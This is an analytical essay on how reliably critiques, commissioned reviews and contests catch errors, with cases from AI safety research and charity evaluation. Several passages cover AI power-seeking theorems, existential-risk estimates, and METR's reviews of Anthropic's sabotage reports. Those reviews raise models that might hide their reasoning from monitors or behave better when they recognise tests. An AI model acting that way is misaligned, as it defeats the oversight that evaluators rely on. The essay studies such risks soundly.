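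In the comments on *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistician who works with METR said that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had measured times. The rest had estimates of how long a person would take. This was visible in METR's public data, though under an unclear label, and the statistician found it surprising that public critics had given the problem so little attention. The post had treated all the recorded times as known, and its author asked in the thread how METR had obtained them.

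### A corrected proof and a dispute over assumptions

Mathematical work offers a cleaner test of commenters because they and the researchers usually accept the same standard of proof. Alexander Turner and colleagues worked on theorems about whether a system that pursues its goal perfectly would tend to seek power. Turner discussed the work on the Alignment Forum from 2019, and NeurIPS published the paper, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, in 2021. A forum reader found an error in the proof of Lemma 3. Turner fixed it, and the central claim still held.

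A longer dispute concerned what the theorems need to assume. Their basic idea is that an agent will usually prefer the action that keeps more outcomes available. Suppose an agent can go left to one final outcome or right to three others, and we assign each of the four outcomes a random value. The best outcome has a 3 in 4 chance of being on the right, so most possible goals favour going right. If going left also led to three distinct outcomes, the chance would fall to 1 in 2 and the preference would disappear.

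The result therefore depends on the environment's structure and on which outcomes the model distinguishes. The abstract of the NeurIPS paper states that certain symmetries in the environment are sufficient to produce the tendency. A forum commenter objected that the paper never explained in plain terms which environments qualify, so readers had to work this out from the formal definitions. The paper omitted important information if a reader could reasonably take the claim to cover environments where it fails, but the objection was about presentation if the formal conditions were enough for the intended audience.

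NeurIPS referees accepted the paper without requiring the explanation that the commenter wanted. This is weak evidence that the commenter was the better reviewer, because the referees may have considered the point and thought the definitions sufficient. Turner later became critical of the work because training does not generally produce systems that pursue a goal perfectly. This separate objection leaves the theorems true but makes them less relevant to real AI systems, so checking the proofs would not have uncovered it.

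### Two empirical claims that did not hold up

Critics had a larger effect on a claim about forecasting. In September 2024, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, announced an automated forecaster based on GPT-4o and described it as superhuman, without waiting for peer review. On 177 past questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the forecaster was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 87.0% for the site's human crowd.

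Within days, other forecasting researchers argued that answers had leaked into the test. To test a forecaster on past questions, researchers must hide everything published after each question opened. Danny Halawi, who had worked on an earlier AI forecaster, pointed out that GPT-4o had information about events after its supposed cut-off date and that the search tool could return later information. When Halawi then ran the published code on 324 newer questions, the system's Brier score (average squared error, so lower is better) was 0.195, compared with 0.141 for the crowd.

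The retest reversed the main conclusion about that system, but it doesn't show what later forecasters can do. It also illustrates why running code can be more useful than reading a report. A reader could suspect a leak from the description of the method, but finding out how much the leak affected the results required testing the system on new questions.

It took longer to overturn an inference about contrast-consistent search, a method for finding "latent knowledge" in a language model's internal activity. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced it in December 2022 in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, which ICLR accepted for 2023. The method pairs each question with the answer "yes" and with the answer "no", then trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activity, to give the two versions probabilities that add up to one, with one near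 zero and the other near one. The probe often classified statements accurately, even though it was trained without labels showing which answers were correct.

In March 2023, Fabien Roger reported on the Alignment Forum that more than 20 quite different probes did about as well on most datasets, which made it doubtful that the method had found a unique representation of truth. In December 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved more generally that a probe can meet both training conditions perfectly by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains a certain word, instead of truth. Such a probe gives "yes" a probability of one and "no" a probability of zero when the property is present, and does the reverse when it is absent. When they added an irrelevant word, "banana" or "shed", to each question, the probe often learned to detect which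 word it was.

The accuracy figures in the original paper still stand, but the inference that consistency alone identifies a model's knowledge does not. ICLR's referees had let the paper through. A forum post raised serious doubts within three months, and a research team published a more complete refutation after a year. The forum post therefore deserves partial credit for catching the error.

### When the critique contains the error

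Public critiques usually get no more checking than the work they attack. The outside reanalysis of METR's data claimed that METR's horizons at 80% success were roughly ten times too long. It argued that METR had calculated the horizon for a task of typical difficulty, whereas users care about a random task of a given length. Some tasks are much harder than others that take people equally long, and the harder ones lower the average success rate.

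METR researchers replied that their method was closer to the random-task version, because each curve was fitted to every attempt at every task, including the unusually hard ones. The author conceded that the description of METR's method had been wrong, but did not abandon the lower estimate. For the newest model in the analysis, the competing figures were:

| Method | 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's published figure | 42 minutes |
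| Reanalysis, task of typical difficulty | about 110 minutes |
| Reanalysis, random task | about 5 minutes |

The statistician who works with METR had also built a model for random tasks and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. One likely reason for the disagreement is that the reanalysis treated the noise in estimated task times as real differences in difficulty. The statistician's comment originally misreported the results and was edited after another reader noticed. The thread corrected two mistakes by critics and commenters but did not establish the right 80% horizon.

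A more widely shared mistake appeared in a reply to *The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper by Apple researchers, which reported that AI reasoning models fail completely once puzzles become complex enough. Within days, Alex Lawsen posted the reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with Anthropic's Claude Opus listed as co-author. It argued that the models had run out of room to write their answers to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs.

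A solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks take 1,023. The reply assumed that the answer's length grows with the square of the number of moves, which gives over five million tokens at five tokens per move. But the model has to list each move only once. Even at ten tokens per move, the answer needs about 10,000 tokens, well within the 64,000 that Apple allowed, so the answer's length alone could not explain failures with ten disks.

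The same reply made a correct and important point about another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river. Apple had included unsolvable versions, with six or more pairs and a boat for three, and had counted the models' answers to them as failures. Lawsen later acknowledged the reply's errors and explained that it had begun as a joke. Anyone who accepted or dismissed the whole reply would have been wrong about one of the two puzzles.

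### The 2021 review trial on the Alignment Forum

All of these critics chose which work to critique. In February 2021, Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret tried a more systematic approach on the Alignment Forum. They asked readers to suggest posts, read the chosen ones closely, and published reviews modelled on good refereeing. They wanted to learn how much useful feedback people could give if they treated reviewing as a job, and whether researchers could usefully review alignment work outside their own speciality.

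Sceptics of forum review often complain that commenters rarely engage with technical detail, and Shimi started the trial for a similar reason. Shimi admitted to commenting mostly on posts close to Shimi's own research, or using them as a prompt for new ideas, and thought many others did the same. A thread can therefore have many comments but little checking. The Lemma 3 correction and titotal's work on the AI 2027 code show that some readers do check the details, but these examples do not refute the sceptics' claim about what usually happens.

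The trial produced only a few reviews. One, in March 2021, examined an essay by Kokotajlo about what AI developers could do with vastly more computing power, and another, in June, covered a research agenda. The reviewers discussed the structure of the arguments and what the authors had left unclear. This feedback is valuable for conceptual work, but it produces few reports that anyone could score as right or wrong. The trial had no planted errors and no second set of reviewers for comparison. It showed that volunteers could write structured reviews, but not whether they would catch more errors than ordinary commenters.

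### Why the cases give no catch rate

The successful critics tested the work themselves. titotal replotted the curves, Halawi reran the forecaster, and Farquhar and colleagues built an experiment in which the method should fail. They had relevant skills and enough interest to spend many hours, and in the first two cases they could use the original code. The work they examined was also prominent. An obscure post with no code and few expert readers lacks most of these advantages, so these successes probably overstate how well comments catch errors in less prominent work.

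Authors admitted specific mistakes more readily than they gave up their main conclusions. Lifland and Kokotajlo withdrew an argument but kept their view of 2027, and METR revised its figures but defended its trend. They may have been stubborn, or most of the errors may have been too small to change the conclusions. Critics and authors often disagree about which explanation is right.

This evidence doesn't give a catch rate, because nobody knows how many errors the work contained. titotal reported three mistakes that the authors accepted. The catch rate was 75% if the supplement had four errors and 10% if it had 30. Counting the disputed points would also change the rate. Capture-recapture cannot estimate the total number of errors, because public critics do not search independently.

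METR's regularisation mistake went uncorrected for months despite review by draft readers, referees and a prominent critic. But it is only one error, and it is not known how many readers examined the code that contained it. If hundreds did, the miss is strong evidence against relying on public scrutiny, but if nobody did, it shows only that publishing code does not guarantee that anyone will read it.

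## Errors that commissioned reviews caught and missed

METR's code was public, but nobody outside METR had the job of checking it. A commissioned review gives somebody that job, although the commissioner usually also wants something else, such as advice on a grant or an opinion on whether an AI model is safe. The published reviews of AI safety work therefore identify a few clear errors, including a faulty proof, among many pages of judgement about whether the work matters.

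### Open Philanthropy's reviews of MIRI papers

In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy was deciding how much money to give the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's mathematical work did not always fit an academic field, and few people were clearly qualified to assess it. MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months that it considered noteworthy, favouring work by newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request.

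Each of the four written papers had two reviewers from among four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Open Philanthropy also recruited eight outside reviewers, of whom seven were computer science professors and one was a graduate student. Three papers had two outside reviewers each, and the other had only one because so few people had the right background. These assignments account for seven of the eight. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, so Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, reviewed a presentation of it.

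Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine of these reviews. It omits the reviews of an unpublished draft and the reviews by one adviser who did not give permission.

The outside reviewers' form covered whether each paper addressed its questions in a logically defensible way, as well as its novelty, difficulty, significance and clarity. The advisers' form made comments on technical quality optional and marked significance for AI safety as the most important part. Outside reviewers could also skip the technical questions, and one reviewer of the paper *Inductive Coherence* left them blank but remarked elsewhere that the theorems "seem correct".

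### The gap in the proof of Lemma 7

The clearest catch was in Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor's *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (2016), which is about predicting the results of long computations when some results arrive only after enormous delays. Its algorithm, EvOp, chooses which forecaster to copy from a list of candidates. It compares them in pairs, counting a prediction only if the result of the previous counted prediction was already available. The main theorem states that if the list includes a forecaster that always makes the best possible predictions from the evidence, EvOp's predictions will converge to that forecaster's.

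Lemma 7 is a step towards this theorem. A worse forecaster can get lucky and temporarily lead the best one, so the proof must show that such a lead stays limited. It uses an inequality: for any fixed number M, the probability that the lead reaches M is at most e^(−bM), where b is a positive constant. EvOp also gives the best forecaster a small allowance, c, for each comparison, so after t comparisons a rival's lead must reach Λ + ct to count as a lead of Λ.

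The authors applied the inequality with M = Λ + ct, but set t to the number of comparisons completed so far. That number is random, because it depends on what the forecasters predicted and when the results arrived. The inequality holds only for an M fixed in advance.

For example, the probability of rolling at least M on a fair die is (7 − M) ÷ 6 for any fixed M from 1 to 6. But if M is whatever number the die shows, the roll is always at least M, so the probability is 1. The formula fails because M now depends on the roll. The reviewer made the same point by setting M equal to the lead.

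The reviewer also suggested a repair. The inequality is valid for each fixed t, and if the lead ever gets too large, it must do so at some value of t. Adding the probabilities for every t gives an upper limit on the chance of this ever happening:

e^(−bΛ) + e^(−b(Λ + c)) + e^(−b(Λ + 2c)) + … = e^(−bΛ) ÷ (1 − e^(−bc))

For example, the limit is about 0.0005 when b = 1, c = 0.1 and Λ = 10. It shrinks towards zero as Λ grows, which this step of the proof requires.

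The same reviewer reported two other problems with the lemma. Some definitions depended on the total number of comparisons that would be made, so they might reveal information about the future, and an average that the authors took to be zero might not be zero. The authors had also assumed without proof that their random quantities formed a Markov chain, a sequence in which the next step depends only on the current one. The reviewer concluded that the paper had not established its results, but suspected that the proof could be fixed "with considerable effort".

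Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director and a co-author of the paper, replied in September 2016, five months after the paper appeared. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016), he agreed that the proof was "a bit lax". Jessica Taylor, another co-author, published a note clarifying the definitions and confirming the Markov chain, and MIRI updated the paper. The current online version adds the probabilities over fixed values of t, as the reviewer suggested. It also has a footnote that describes one definition as "somewhat ill-defined" because it involves a random quantity, and gives a more precise definition.

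The gap counts as an error because the authors accepted that the proof needed repair. It was not severe, since the theorem still held, but a reader of the original paper could not have known that. Repairing the proof required someone who understood both probability theory and this kind of learning problem.

### What the paper's other reviewers noticed

None of the other published reviews of this paper mentions the problems in Lemma 7.

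| Reviewer | Technical problems reported |
|---|---|
| First outside reviewer | Gaps in Lemma 7, which also affect Lemma 8; a mistaken account of earlier research |
| Second outside reviewer | A doubtful argument for abandoning the usual measure of performance; an ambiguous definition; proofs that need more rigour |
| First adviser | A proof that seems more complicated than necessary |
| Second adviser | Review not published |

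The second outside reviewer came closest to finding the error, complaining of "hand-waving" and doubting that all the arguments were rigorous. The complaint was fair, but the reviewer did not identify which step needed fixing. In their reading notes, the adviser briefly questioned how the main theorem could be true when one of its quantities is random, then suggested an answer. The adviser stopped taking notes soon afterwards and rated the technical quality as reasonable. This adviser was mainly assessing the paper's value for AI safety, so the miss is weak evidence of how well the same person would have done if asked to check every line.

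The two outside reviewers identified no specific problem in common, so the capture-recapture formula lacks the overlap it needs. They also differed in their knowledge of earlier research. The first pointed out that the paper wrongly described a 2013 result as requiring bounded delays, and named a 2015 theorem that the authors had missed. The second knew of no other paper on unbounded delays. An author who had received only the second review would have believed that the problem was new.

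The reviewers' estimates of difficulty differed just as much. The second reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. The first thought an expert could reproduce them in a couple of weeks but would need another month or two to write a correct proof, because the random quantities were hard to handle. Finding the gap probably made the work look harder to the first reviewer.

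The first reviewer asked why the authors had ignored a standard method, which averages the forecasters' predictions and gives more weight to forecasters with better records. Soares replied that the paper already contained an example designed to make this method fail. In that example, the forecasters predict a series of fair coin tosses, and each toss counts ten times as much as the one before. After a toss comes up heads, a gambler who always bets on heads has an average loss of at most 0.1, while a forecaster who correctly gives each side a 50% chance has a loss of 0.25. The standard method would then give the gambler more weight. If Soares was right, the reviewer's objection was mistaken, though better writing might have prevented it.

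The reviews of the other papers caught one more small error. An adviser reading *Inductive Coherence* noticed an overstatement in an accompanying blog post, where Soares had written that the axioms of probability force a probability of 0 or 1 onto any statement that could be deduced in principle. The adviser pointed out that this follows only if the probabilities respect the logical relations between statements. Soares called this "a good point" and explained that the post referred to distributions that do.

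### MIRI's predictions of the reviews

Before sending out the papers, Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy asked Soares to predict how reviewers would react. Soares gave *Asymptotic Convergence* a 35% chance of a bad reception from outside reviewers, a 57% chance of a "meh" one and an 8% chance of a good one. He also predicted complaints that the paper didn't use standard simplifications, and two reviewers made that complaint. But he wrote that he would be "quite surprised if the reviewers found serious technical flaws".

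These predictions help identify counterfactual catches. Authors often know about weaknesses before a reviewer mentions them, and it is easy to claim afterwards that they already knew. Soares had written down what he expected, and his list did not include the Lemma 7 gap. This is good evidence that the authors were not about to fix it themselves, though a later reader might still have found it.

Whether the prediction was wrong depends on what counts as a serious flaw. The reviewer reported "important problems" in a main ingredient of the proof, but Soares considered them minor enough to clear up in a short note. The prediction would have been a better test if Soares had defined a serious flaw in advance, for example as one that required correcting a proof.

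Soares's predictions about reception are hard to score because the reviewers did not rate papers as good, meh or bad. One prediction seems to have been wrong. Soares gave *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, a paper on formal logic, only a 10% chance of a good reception, but its outside reviewer called it "exceptionally well-written" and described its results as an important milestone.

The predictions also affect how much a lukewarm review should count against MIRI. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI expected reviewers to be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless they discussed the work for much longer than they had time for. Suppose there was an 80% chance of lukewarm reviews in either case. They would then be no evidence about progress. If the chance was 80% without substantial progress and 40% with it, lukewarm reviews would double the odds that MIRI had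 not made substantial progress. Nobody knows the right figures. A gap in a proof doesn't raise this problem, because anyone with the expertise can check it.

### Twelve reviews of an argument about AI risk

Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews of work by its own staff. In an April 2021 draft, *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, the analyst Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems would seek power and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith split the argument into six premises:

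1. It becomes feasible to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and outperform people at tasks that confer it (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of these systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion in damage (65%).
5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
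6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Each percentage assumes that the earlier premises are true. Multiplying all six gives about 5%.

Twelve reviewers, two of them anonymous, allowed publication of their comments. They answered a questionnaire that asked whether each section was persuasive and what probability they would give each premise and overall. *Alignment report reviewer questions* (Aschenbrenner, 2021) is one completed copy, with Carlsmith's replies added. A reviewer answering these questions has little reason to check calculations or look up the cited sources.

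The overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. The table compares four reviewers' answers with Carlsmith's on three of the premises.

| | Feasible by 2070 | Safe versions much harder | Permanent disempowerment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 40% | 20% | 0.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 30% | 75% | 2% |
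| Joe Carlsmith | 65% | 40% | 40% | 5% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 75% | 95% | 65% |

These numbers are useful because they show where people disagree. Thorstad was more confident than Carlsmith that such systems were feasible, but gave the premise about safe versions a probability of 0.1%, compared with Carlsmith's 40%. Wallace thought the systems probably would not exist by 2070, but that permanent disempowerment was likely if they caused great damage. Nobody can count these differences as caught errors, because the reviewers and Carlsmith share no accepted standard for deciding which probabilities are right, and the outcome will not be known for decades.

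Twenty-one superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, answered a similar questionnaire in 2023. Their median overall estimate was 1%. In another disagreement of judgement, Carlsmith did not move his estimate far towards theirs. He said their written arguments were mostly unpersuasive and their record on such long-term questions was less proven.

One objection came closer to identifying an error. Several reviewers worried that dividing an argument into many stages lowers the final probability, because people hesitate to give any one stage a very high probability. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to about 44%, but he gave an overall figure of 65%, partly for this reason. Ben Garfinkel's multiplied to 0.4%, and he later wrote that he would have expected a couple of percent. Both of Garfinkel's figures were for the same event, so at least one was wrong by his own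 standard. Carlsmith sympathized with the objection and said he was considering how to address it.

Carlsmith also conceded to Aschenbrenner that people should question whether the ability to plan gives AI systems an advantage in gaining power. In a discussion with Kokotajlo about timelines, he admitted that he had read one of Kokotajlo's premises "wrongly, and too quickly", and said he would correct his response. That error was in his reply to a reviewer, not in the original report.

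Carlsmith rejected Aschenbrenner's main objection, that competition between AI systems would keep dangerous ones in check unless one suddenly pulled far ahead. He answered that competing systems could still leave people powerless, much as competing humans have done to chimpanzees. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, agreed that the risk was at least 5% but considered that figure "much too low". A year after the draft, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. A count of revisions would include this change, although it was a new judgement rather than a correction.

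### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, which made a mistake in its own time-horizon analysis, also reviews the work of others. Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its AI models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. These reports combine test results with long chains of argument, so they can contain both plain mistakes and conclusions that the evidence does not support.

In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. Anthropic supplied drafts with and without the passages it planned to redact, and answered requests for more evidence. METR agreed that the risk was low but questioned a claim that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. Anthropic had not specified which tasks it meant, and METR thought the claim did not cover simple reasoning about whether the model was being tested. Some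 conclusions about the model's behaviour and how reliably people could monitor it might therefore have been overconfident.

In March, METR (2026) published two reviews of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It again accepted the conclusion but found several supporting claims weak. One concern was that the model might have behaved better in tests because it recognised them. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, which suggested that the assessment might have missed more. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

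METR (2026) found the most definite error in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that models up to Opus 4.6 were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative, although that person might have answered differently. The mistake is small, but it matters more in a small sample, and METR also criticised the sample size.

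METR's more important objection was that, even with the correct count, the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of how Anthropic had worded the questions and because people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately. The argument also did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely. METR judged the evidence inadequate and wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field.

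A reviewer can therefore catch an unsupported inference even when the conclusion is true. Scoring the review only by whether METR agreed with Anthropic would not count this catch. The distinction also matters for future models, because a company deciding whether to release one won't have evidence that emerges after release, so the original argument has to be good enough without it.

In its next report, in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In a November review, METR concluded that the report had understated the acceleration. In a separate assessment that month, METR estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and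 October 2025.

That estimate alone does not prove the August statement false, because the pace of model improvement can differ from the pace of the research work, and METR's assessment described October. The finding is also much harder for outsiders to check than a miscounted survey answer, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster.

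### Reviews of the original and revised reports

METR's 2026 reviews came in pairs. In March it reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report, one completed on 11 February and one that METR received on 3 March. In May it reviewed the 27 April version of the research-automation section, then published *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which accounted for expected changes. Each review has an appendix explaining how the two differ, and METR recommends that readers use the review of the original version.

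Publishing one review from before the authors respond and another from after shows readers what the reviewer first objected to and which objections remained. This preserves evidence of catches that usually disappears when authors make corrections before publication. Some of that evidence was lost in October 2025, when both Anthropic's report and METR's review went through several revisions before anyone outside saw them. If the first review lists 12 problems and the second repeats five, the authors have resolved seven, or 58%, to the reviewer's satisfaction. Because the same reviewer applied the same standard both times, a change of reviewer cannot explain the improvement.

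Pairs still have limits, because Anthropic could have made some changes for reasons unrelated to METR's comments, and a reviewer may judge revisions it suggested favorably. The May pair is weaker evidence than the March pair because METR was anticipating changes rather than reading a finished revision. METR promised another update if the public version differed in ways that affected its opinion. Neither pair gives a catch rate, since METR could have missed the same error in both versions.

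### Access, independence and cost

Invited reviewers can find mistakes that the public cannot see. For example, a reader who sees only a survey's totals cannot tell a blank answer from a "no". METR also saw unredacted text and could ask Anthropic for more evidence, while a forum commenter who asks might not get a reply.

The company under review decides who gets this access and what they see, so a reviewer who wants another invitation has a reason to be gentle. METR still published its view that Anthropic's evidence did not support the conclusion, so dependence on access did not prevent serious criticism in that case. But outsiders cannot see criticism that a reviewer withheld, and when the evidence is secret, they cannot easily catch the reviewer's own errors.

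Open Philanthropy's arrangement gave MIRI less control. MIRI chose the papers, but the funder chose the reviewers and kept their names secret. Anonymity probably made it easier for reviewers to be candid. One wrote that MIRI's researchers had "no real computer science sensibilities", but admitted not having read their other papers carefully. Anonymity also prevents readers from judging how well each reviewer knew the subject. Carlsmith's employer selected his reviewers and shared their answers with him by default, but they could send private comments to Beckstead.

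Reviews can take a lot of experts' time even when there is no fee. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda, and the advisers and decision-makers met for a full day. MIRI's senior staff gave so much time that Open Philanthropy cited it as one reason for making a grant. This would be far too much time to spend just to find one gap in a proof and a few smaller mistakes. But the reviews, in which advisers compared the work to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, also helped Open Philanthropy decide to give MIRI $500,000 instead of $1.5 million a year for two years. The time is easier to justify for a decision involving up to $3 million.

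### Paid reviews that readers can see

The Alignment Journal and The Unjournal could make this kind of expert reading more regular. Because the Alignment Journal focuses on theory, its paid reviewers should see many proofs like that of Lemma 7. An editor could ask one reviewer to check the proofs and another to assess the paper's importance, instead of relying on a single form for both. Payment alone would not guarantee a careful check. MIRI's two outside reviewers had the same paper and questions, but only one reported the gap.

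The Unjournal publishes evaluations and author responses, so readers can already see what an evaluator criticised and whether the authors accepted it. Someone could separate errors from disagreements in these exchanges and calculate how often authors concede, which The Unjournal's ratings of overall quality don't show. However, the result would apply to economics and other social sciences.

Neither organisation appears to have published a catch rate. The Alignment Journal began inviting papers only in September 2026, so it has had little time to produce one. If authors fix an error during the journal's review, the planned reviewer abstract might not mention it. The journal could preserve a record of such errors by publishing the submitted version and the first reviews alongside the final paper, much as METR preserved its reviews of Anthropic's original reports.

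## What contests, bounties and debates have found

A commissioned reviewer usually earns the same fee whether or not the work contains errors. A contest entrant does best by submitting one important, well-written criticism. Someone paid per error does best by reporting many small mistakes that nobody can dispute, unless serious ones pay more. A debater gains from anything that makes the judge doubt the other side's case, whether or not it is an error.

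### Contests reward important criticism

In 2022 and 2023, three contests invited criticism of charity research, AI forecasts and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

| Contest | Entries | Prize money | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's Change Our Mind Contest, 2022 | 49 | $99,500 | 2 first prizes, 8 honorable mentions, 39 participation prizes |
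| Effective altruism criticism contest, 2022 | 341 | $120,000 | 31 entries |
| Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest, 2023 | 135 | $225,000 | 6 entries |

GiveWell uses spreadsheets to estimate how much good a donation does, and these estimates help it choose which charities to recommend. To win even the $500 participation prize in its contest, a critique had to propose a change that could make a material difference to GiveWell's final estimates, so someone who had found only a harmless formula error had no reason to enter. A GiveWell researcher read all 49 entries and identified 100 separate suggestions.

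One of the two $20,000 first prizes went to Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present for a critique of GiveWell's estimates for water treatment, including a programme that installs chlorine dispensers at rural water points. *An Examination of GiveWell's Water Quality Intervention Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* reported five findings, which together lowered the estimated cost-effectiveness of the dispensers by 23%. GiveWell expected to lower it by only 5–10%. It agreed that one calculation contained "a likely error" with a small effect, and that it had treated future deaths inconsistently across programmes without realising it. It rejected other suggestions as a matter of judgement, such as including a trial whose results it found implausible. Wiecek rechecked the entry's analysis in *A few comments on cost-effectiveness of water quality interventions* and got a result closer to GiveWell's.

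Noah Haber won the other first prize for an argument about the "optimizer's curse", in which people who pick the option with the highest estimate overestimate its value on average. Suppose two programmes are both worth 10. A funder measures one accurately, but its estimate for the other is equally likely to be 6 or 14. The funder chooses the second programme only when the estimate is 14, so across both cases the chosen programme has an average estimate of 12 but a true value of 10. Haber recommended ranking programmes by a cautious figure, such as the 20th percentile of plausible values.

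In December 2023, GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* rejected that rule. GiveWell already marks down doubtful evidence, for example by cutting the measured effect of childhood deworming on adult income by 87%, and argued that a further penalty would overcorrect. But it promised to routinely state a range for its main inputs, and it conceded that its country-by-country data on insecticide resistance were probably mostly noise. It also acknowledged that nobody can tell which approach is more accurate without knowing the true values. Haber's entry changed GiveWell's practice and helped expose a weak input, but the main dispute is still a matter of judgement.

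The clearest change to an estimate came from a critique written before the contest. In July 2022, three researchers at the Happier Lives Institute argued that GiveWell should not assume that the income benefits of deworming stay constant over time. GiveWell gave the institute $20,000 for inspiring the contest and estimated that an earlier correction would have influenced $2–8 million in funding. GiveWell (2023) records that allowing for decay lowered its deworming estimates by 10–12%. The same critique received $1,000 in the effective altruism contest, so the size of a prize is a poor measure of how much an error matters.

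Some entries pointed to problems GiveWell already knew about. Several criticised its calculation of deaths from malaria, which GiveWell had corrected internally months earlier without yet publishing the correction. None identified the precise problem, and some wrongly thought GiveWell had left out indirect deaths from the disease. GiveWell said such entries could help it decide what to fix first, but they did not catch errors it would otherwise have missed.

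### The error that contest entrants could not see

A much larger problem with the dispensers was in the data behind GiveWell's spreadsheet. GiveWell made a $65 million grant for the programme in 2022, when monitoring by Evidence Action, the charity that runs it, suggested that 5 million people in Malawi and Uganda used the dispensers. An independent survey in 2025 put the number below 2 million, GiveWell said in a February 2026 podcast. GiveWell had estimated that the original grant was seven times as cost-effective as its benchmark, direct cash transfers. It estimated that a renewal in those two countries would be about twice as cost-effective as the benchmark, and declined to fund it.

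Several biases combined to cause the discrepancy. Evidence Action's own staff judged chlorine levels by comparing test results with a colour wheel, and the households they visited were more likely than average to use the dispensers. GiveWell's water team counted five or six biases, which together roughly tripled the apparent number of users. Five biases that each inflated the figure by 25% would roughly triple it, because 1.25⁵ is about 3. According to Evidence Action's *Following the evidence, even when it's hard*, supervisors had telephoned 5–10% of the surveyed households and analysts had looked for unusual patterns in the data. These checks established that staff had followed the procedure but did not show whether its results were accurate.

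The contest entrants had little chance of finding this because they could question the formulas and cited studies but could not test the water in thousands of homes. The independent survey cost a little over $900,000, about nine times the contest's total prize money. AI safety research has the same weakness when critics can read a paper's analysis but cannot collect its data again.

### Which winners found errors

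The effective altruism contest accepted a wider range of criticism. *Announcing a contest* invited everything from fact-checking to philosophical critiques. The three top prizes went to very different work:

- Alex Bates received $25,000 for two posts. One rebuilt GiveWell's model and noted some minor errors, but its main complaint was that GiveWell did not analyse uncertainty.
- Jennifer Lin received $20,000 for a review of Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which forecasts when transformative AI might arrive. Lin argued that the report had not shown that a search through possible algorithms could find one capable of general intelligence.
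- Lukas Gloor received $20,000 for a new framework for population ethics, the study of how to weigh choices that affect who will exist.

Only Bates's work reported clear errors, and it won for other reasons. Some judges thought Bates overstated the case by calling the missing uncertainty analysis an "extremely severe" error. Lin's objection would count as identifying an unsupported inference if Cotra's conclusion needed the missing step, but the judges did not rule on whether it did. Gloor offered an alternative view.

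The judges did not check each claim. They cast nearly 800 votes on the 341 entries, about 2.3 per entry, and not every judge read every winner. They knew of minor errors in a critique of Animal Charity Evaluators, a group that recommends animal charities, but still gave it $5,000. They also gave $1,000 each to an essay by David Thorstad on existential risk and to a reader whose comment rebutted it. Paying for both makes sense if the aim is good discussion, but counting prizes would mean counting both as successful criticisms.

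Open Philanthropy's contest was even less focused on finding errors, because Open Philanthropy asked for considerations that might change its views about when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. One first prize went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that financial markets were not pricing in transformative AI within 30 years. The other went to Quintin Pope, who argued that human evolution is no evidence for a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly outgrow the methods that kept it safe. Pope was alleging an unsupported inference in other people's arguments. The other four winners mainly argued for lower estimates of the risk or for ways of estimating it.

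The judges had no agreed standard for deciding who was right. Their own estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe, if human-level AI arrived by 2070, ranged from about 5% to 50%. Open Philanthropy warned that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries and that another panel could reasonably have chosen different winners. Some readers took the results as a sign that the organisation had become less worried about AI. A staff member replied that the winners had not changed the judges' views much, and that a contest seeking challenges to those views would favour sceptics.

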